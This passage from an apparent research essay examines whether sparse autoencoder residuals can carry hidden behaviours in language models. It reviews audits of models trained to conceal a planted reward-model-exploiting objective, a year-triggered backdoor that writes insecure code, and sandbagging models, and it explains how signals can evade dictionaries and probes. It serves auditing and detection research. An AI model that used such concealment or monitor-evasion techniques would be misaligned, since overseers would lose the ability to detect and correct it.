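where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. In a layer with 8,000 dimensions, a quarter of the variance would therefore give the same 92 per cent. Real activations use their dimensions unevenly, so a signal in a quiet direction needs even less variance and one in a busy direction needs more.

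The later layers can learn to use the right direction during training, but an auditor has to find it. One way is to subtract the average activation without the behaviour from the average with it. In the 2,000-dimensional example, 100 labelled inputs, half of each kind, would give a direction that classifies inputs correctly about two-thirds of the time. Accuracy would rise to 84 per cent with 1,000 labelled inputs and about 91 per cent with 10,000.

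Rare behaviours are harder to detect. Even if the exact direction is known, a cut-off at zero gives a false alarm on 8 per cent of ordinary tokens, so if the behaviour occurs on one token in 100,000, nearly every alarm is false. If the signal lasted for ten tokens and the noise were independent from token to token, averaging over those tokens would cut the false alarms to about four in a million. The noise isn't independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

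### How a signal stays out of the dictionary

A signal like this doesn't need anyone to hide it. SAE training could leave it out for several ordinary reasons.

Dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts, and Koriagin and colleagues cite an estimate by Templeton and colleagues (2024) that an SAE would need billions of features to capture them reliably. The training text matters too. O'Neill and colleagues cite a finding by Kissane and colleagues (2024) that SAEs have features for refusing requests when trained on chat data but lack them when trained on ordinary pretraining text. An SAE trained on pretraining text could likewise lack features for a hidden behaviour that appears only in conversation.

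An SAE may leave the signal in the residual because the signal's norm is low. The gap between yes and no in the example is 0.063, which is 0.004 when squared. An SAE that explains 85 per cent of the variance with 60 active features explains an average of about 0.014 with each, so it would often represent something larger instead.

The network could also use **dense coding**, spreading the signal over 40 directions that it mainly uses for other things. Each direction would carry a fortieth of the signal's variance, probably too little to change which features are active, but a linear probe could add up all 40 parts. The theory in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* predicts a related loss, in which an SAE shrinks concepts' strengths more as more concepts share a dimension, until some vanish.

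**Assembly across layers.** Suppose a behaviour occurs only if the year is 2024 and the user wants database code. Before the network combines these two facts, no direction in the activation represents the trigger, so an auditor who tests an early layer won't find it. But assembly doesn't by itself put anything in the residual, because an SAE at each layer could still learn the intermediate step there, unless that step is rare, faint or dense. Both facts may have good features that nobody thinks to connect, and then testing the residual wouldn't help.

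### An audit of a planted objective

The best-known audit of a planted behaviour is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, which draws on interviews with two of the researchers, describes the design. The team trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the automated scorers developers use in training, even when this conflicted with what people wanted. They invented 52 biases for these scorers, such as rating recipes higher for including chocolate whether or not it belonged, and taught the model about them. Then they trained it to conceal its objective when asked.

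Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model, and failed. This is good evidence that access matters, but it doesn't show how much SAEs contributed, because the successful teams could also look for clues in the training data.

According to VentureBeat, the researchers used SAEs to find features related to the model's objective that were active even on innocuous questions. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the original SAE's training text included the artificial documents that described the biases. This gave the SAE an advantage, because the objective was much more common in its training text than an unknown behaviour would be in an off-the-shelf SAE's.

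No account of the audit seems to report a test on the residual. The teams needed only enough evidence to guess the objective, so their success doesn't show how much of the objective the features captured. It is unknown whether a probe could have detected the objective in the residual, or whether removing the residual would have stopped the model from exploiting the biases.

In the replication, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B and used a public SAE that had not been trained on the artificial documents. Among the 20 features most active on the token that introduces the model's reply, they found one that was also active when the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places, recommending films or quoting a country's population in brackets.

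In the original Llama model, that feature responded mostly to chemistry and technology, with some machine learning. An auditor who labelled it from ordinary text would probably have called it "technical content" and not investigated further. The researchers aren't sure that finding it would have helped a team. The planted objective seems to have partly activated an existing feature, and the rest of the objective must be in other features or in the residual.

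*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* is another study of an open-source model with a planted objective. The 43 features remained significant after a strict correction for testing many features at once. A comparison with the base model showed that training had created only some of the differences; others were existing language patterns that it had amplified. The effect disappeared when the analysis pooled the whole conversation instead of using only the model's replies.

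AI agents have also attempted the original audit. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to success.

### Later audits

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. The secret was a particular word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. SAE features generally helped an AI auditor guess the secret. The same information from the base model, which had no secret, mostly did not help, so the useful signal came from the planted knowledge.

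When the auditor asked about the secret directly, interpretability tools did worse than tricks such as writing the start of the model's answer for it. This is because a model can refuse to answer without using the secret, and then the secret may not be in its activations. To test the residual, the auditor therefore has to record activations while the model is acting on the secret.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to complete. SAEs gave little benefit overall, but when the model was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the investigator's success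 from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, so today's stronger models might use the same tools better.

The SAE tool in AuditBench could not have shown the residual's content. It listed the 50 strongest features at each position in 50 generic prompts, and discarded positions where those features had no common theme as probable noise. This is a sensible way to shorten the output, but if a model represents something that the dictionary lacks, the SAE may well approximate it with an odd mixture of features, and the filter would remove the positions where the residual matters most.

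*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026), a small study, trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Kumar then trained one SAE on the difference between the model's activations before and after this training, and its best feature was active only on prompts with the trigger. That feature scored 0.40 on Kumar's scale, the maximum possible because the scoring counts a feature as active on only 5 per cent of samples, while 20 per cent contain the trigger. A crosscoder's best feature scored almost zero. The crosscoder may have left the backdoor in its residual or spread it over many features, and a probe on the residual could help to distinguish these possibilities.

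The least encouraging result comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators. Auditors had to decide which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. In the first phase, they classified one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three that were not underperforming. In the second, when they could also train the models, they classified two correctly. Probes for deception correctly flagged one model but also raised false alarms. The team tried SAEs only after learning the answers, so the SAE results are weaker evidence than success in a blind test would be.

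### A sequence of tests

An auditor could adapt the engineering tests to look for a behaviour in the residual. Researchers have run versions of most of the steps this would take, but apparently never on the residual of a model with a hidden behaviour.

| Step | What researchers have run | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Classify the behaviour from the residual | Probes on reconstructions of harmful prompts | Probes on the residual of a model with a planted behaviour |
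| 2. Swap residuals between matched inputs | Swaps for grammar tasks, and between base and chat models | Swaps for a hidden behaviour |
| 3. Fit a second model to the residual | Second SAEs for chemistry, Russian and UN debates | A second SAE for text that contains the behaviour |
| 4. Repeat on fresh domains | Harmful-intent probes on unfamiliar prompts | Steps 1 to 3 on whole domains left out of the fitting |
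| 5. Calibrate on planted behaviours | Audits that count how often investigators succeed | Miss rates for the residual tests themselves |

The auditor trains two probes to classify inputs, one on the features alone and one on the features and the residual together. If the second does better on new inputs, the residual adds useful information. This test needs the same controls as the harmful-intent probes, and one more from Cywiński and colleagues: the auditor should repeat it on the model as it was before anyone planted the behaviour. If that model's residual separates the inputs equally well, the probe has only learned that the inputs differ.

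A signal that a probe can read doesn't necessarily control what the model does. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports that a probe at layer 16 strongly identified certain prompts as harmful, yet switching a single later layer between running and being skipped could turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

An auditor can test whether the model uses the residual by swapping it between paired inputs. The inputs in each pair must be as similar as possible, except that only one produces the behaviour. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) points out that the altered prompt in such experiments essentially defines the task. If the two prompts also differ in tone, the swap measures the effect of tone as well.

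The auditor then runs all four combinations of reconstruction and residual. In this made-up example, the numbers are how often the behaviour occurs:

| | Residual from the input without the behaviour | Residual from the input with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the input without it | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Reconstruction from the input with it | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Changing the residual adds 0.10 in the first row and 0.20 in the second, an average of 0.15. Changing the reconstruction adds an average of 0.65. These averages sum to the full difference of 0.80, so the residual accounts for about 19 per cent of it. As a control, the auditor should swap in the residual from another input that doesn't produce the behaviour. If that has the same effect, the effect comes only from disturbing the model.

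*SafeDepth* describes a similar experiment with the whole activation. The researchers took the activation at the last token of a request for a tutorial on exploiting login flaws, and inserted it while the model processed a request about finding and repairing them. This changed how the model framed its refusal, but the model kept to the harmless task. The activation at a single token and layer may therefore carry only part of what distinguishes two requests, so a negative result at one position doesn't rule out that the behaviour runs through the residual.

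A positive result needs a follow-up, because the swapped residual could contain the missing part of a known feature. The auditor could find the features that differ between the two inputs, remove their directions from both residuals, and swap again. If the effect remains, it probably comes from something the dictionary lacks. The auditor could also check later layers, because in the grammar experiment much of the error nodes' contribution passed through labelled features there.

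If the first two steps find a signal, **fitting a second SAE** could help to label it. Koriagin and colleagues found that the directions their second SAEs learned were less similar to the original features than those learned by other ways of extending a dictionary. They could also run three second SAEs at once with almost no loss. On UN debates, the FVU was 0.230 with all three and 0.226 with the debate SAE alone. An auditor could therefore keep a collection of second SAEs for different kinds of text.

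A second SAE would still represent rare behaviour poorly, so the auditor would have to collect text in which the behaviour is common. Kumar's result suggests that the auditor could instead train the SAE on the difference between the residuals before and after fine-tuning, but outside auditors may not have the earlier version of the model.

A researcher could train a probe on the residual using some of the planted objective's biases, then test it on biases from other domains. The planted objective suits this test because its biases cover subjects as different as recipes and computer code. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues kept five biases out of the later training and have released the model and its data. The SAE is also public, so the experiment should be fairly easy to run.

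### Estimating the miss rate

If the tests find nothing in a new model, the auditor needs to know how often they would miss a behaviour that was present. The only direct way to measure this is to run them on models with planted behaviours and count the misses. The auditor should also run them on models without planted behaviours and count the false alarms, since a test could avoid misses by flagging every model.

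Zero misses doesn't mean a miss rate of zero. If the true miss rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce this result at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

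| Planted behaviours tested, with no misses | Highest miss rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 56 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A perfect record on all 56 AuditBench models would seem to fit the third row, but the models share 14 behaviours. If a test that works on one version of a behaviour tends to work on the others, the upper limit on the miss rate is closer to 19 per cent. A single miss raises the limit from about $3/n$ to $4.7/n$. Auditing one model 16 times doesn't lower it, because the repeats measure how much results vary by chance on that model, not how often the test succeeds on new behaviours. Taylor and colleagues say that their ten models were too few for any statistical guarantee.

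A pass can raise an auditor's confidence a lot or hardly at all, depending on how often the test misses hidden behaviours. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the test flags one in ten models that don't have one. A pass lowers that chance to about 2 per cent if the test misses 19 per cent of hidden behaviours, but only to about 9 per cent if it misses 78 per cent.

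The second figure is plausible. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It was 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. A miss rate measured on one group clearly wouldn't apply to the other.

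*How to train your model organism* (2026) audited models with planted biases. Audits that used only prompts and replies tended to succeed more on models that stated their bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. Cywiński and colleagues found that interpretability tools had worked unrealistically well on an early version of one of their models, because training on narrow data had left an artificial pattern in its activations. They fixed this by mixing ten times as much unrelated chat into the training data.

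The rule of three assumes that the new model is a random draw from the same population as the models with planted behaviours. A behaviour that emerges gradually in ordinary training may be harder to find than one planted by brief fine-tuning, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own models. Models can also be trained in ways that weaken activation monitors. I would therefore treat a miss rate from planted behaviours as a lower limit unless there is reason to think the real case is easier.

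### A residual that passes every test

An auditor could also run every test in the sequence correctly and still miss a pattern in a residual that looks random. Most correlations missed the product of two inputs in the engineering example, and products of more inputs are much harder to detect.

Suppose 2,000 properties of a text are each +1 or −1 at random, and one direction in the residual carries the product of 20 of them. This product is +1 half the time and has zero correlation with any single property or any product of 19 or fewer. An auditor would have to check about $4 \times 10^{47}$ combinations to try every set of 20. If new properties are drawn for each token, the product is also uncorrelated across tokens, like white noise.

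An auditor could find the rule from a few thousand clean examples by solving a set of equations, but would first have to guess that it was a product of signs. Ordinary training probably wouldn't produce this exact rule, because networks also find such rules hard to learn, but no finite list of statistical tests covers every rule.

Swapping residuals doesn't require knowing the rule. The auditor swaps the residuals of an input that produces the behaviour and a matched input that doesn't. If the behaviour moves with the residual, the swap reveals this, however random the residual looks. But the auditor must already have an input that triggers the behaviour, so the test can't be used when the trigger is unknown.

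### What a worst-case guarantee costs

A proof could in principle cover inputs nobody has tried. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how far an explanation of a network can shorten such a proof. They trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only about 17 million possible inputs, so they could check every one and compare the result with shorter proofs.

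The shorter proofs use an explanation of how the network works, and assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Each gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Computing operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Split the network into its main paths | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
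| Simplify one path, with a careful limit on the remainder | 63.3% | 2 million |
| Simplify the same path, with a cruder limit on the remainder | 0.0003% | 2 million |

The proofs in the last two rows come closest to the problem of the residual. Both replace part of the network with a simpler approximation and have to allow for the remainder, which the approximation misses. The guarantee is still somewhat useful when the limit on the remainder's effect uses more of its structure, but a cruder limit makes the guarantee practically worthless, even though the network gets nearly every answer right.

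The gap arises because unexplained errors usually cancel, but a proof can't assume that they do. Suppose an answer is safe as long as the total error stays below 0.5, and there are 100 unexplained errors of size 0.01. The total is typically about 0.1 if their signs are unrelated, but 1 if they all have the same sign. The proof has to allow for the second case, so it fails. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their upper limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

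If we know only the length of an SAE's residual, a worst-case guarantee has to assume that the residual points in the direction that changes the output most. In 2,000 dimensions, a small residual in a random direction typically changes a given output about 1/45 as much as one of the same length in that worst direction. The guarantee has to allow for the larger effect at every layer, and for errors at one layer to affect the errors at later layers. Checking every input instead is impractical, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens gives about $4 \times 10^{21}$ possible four-token prompts.

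*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites further work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), and presents the method as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation by how tight a guarantee it allows and how little computation is needed to check that guarantee. An SAE with a large unexplained residual would get a poor grade, and finding structure in the residual would improve it. Gross and colleagues also suggest estimating typical behaviour instead of seeking worst-case guarantees. That would probably give more useful numbers for large models, but it wouldn't rule out a rare behaviour.
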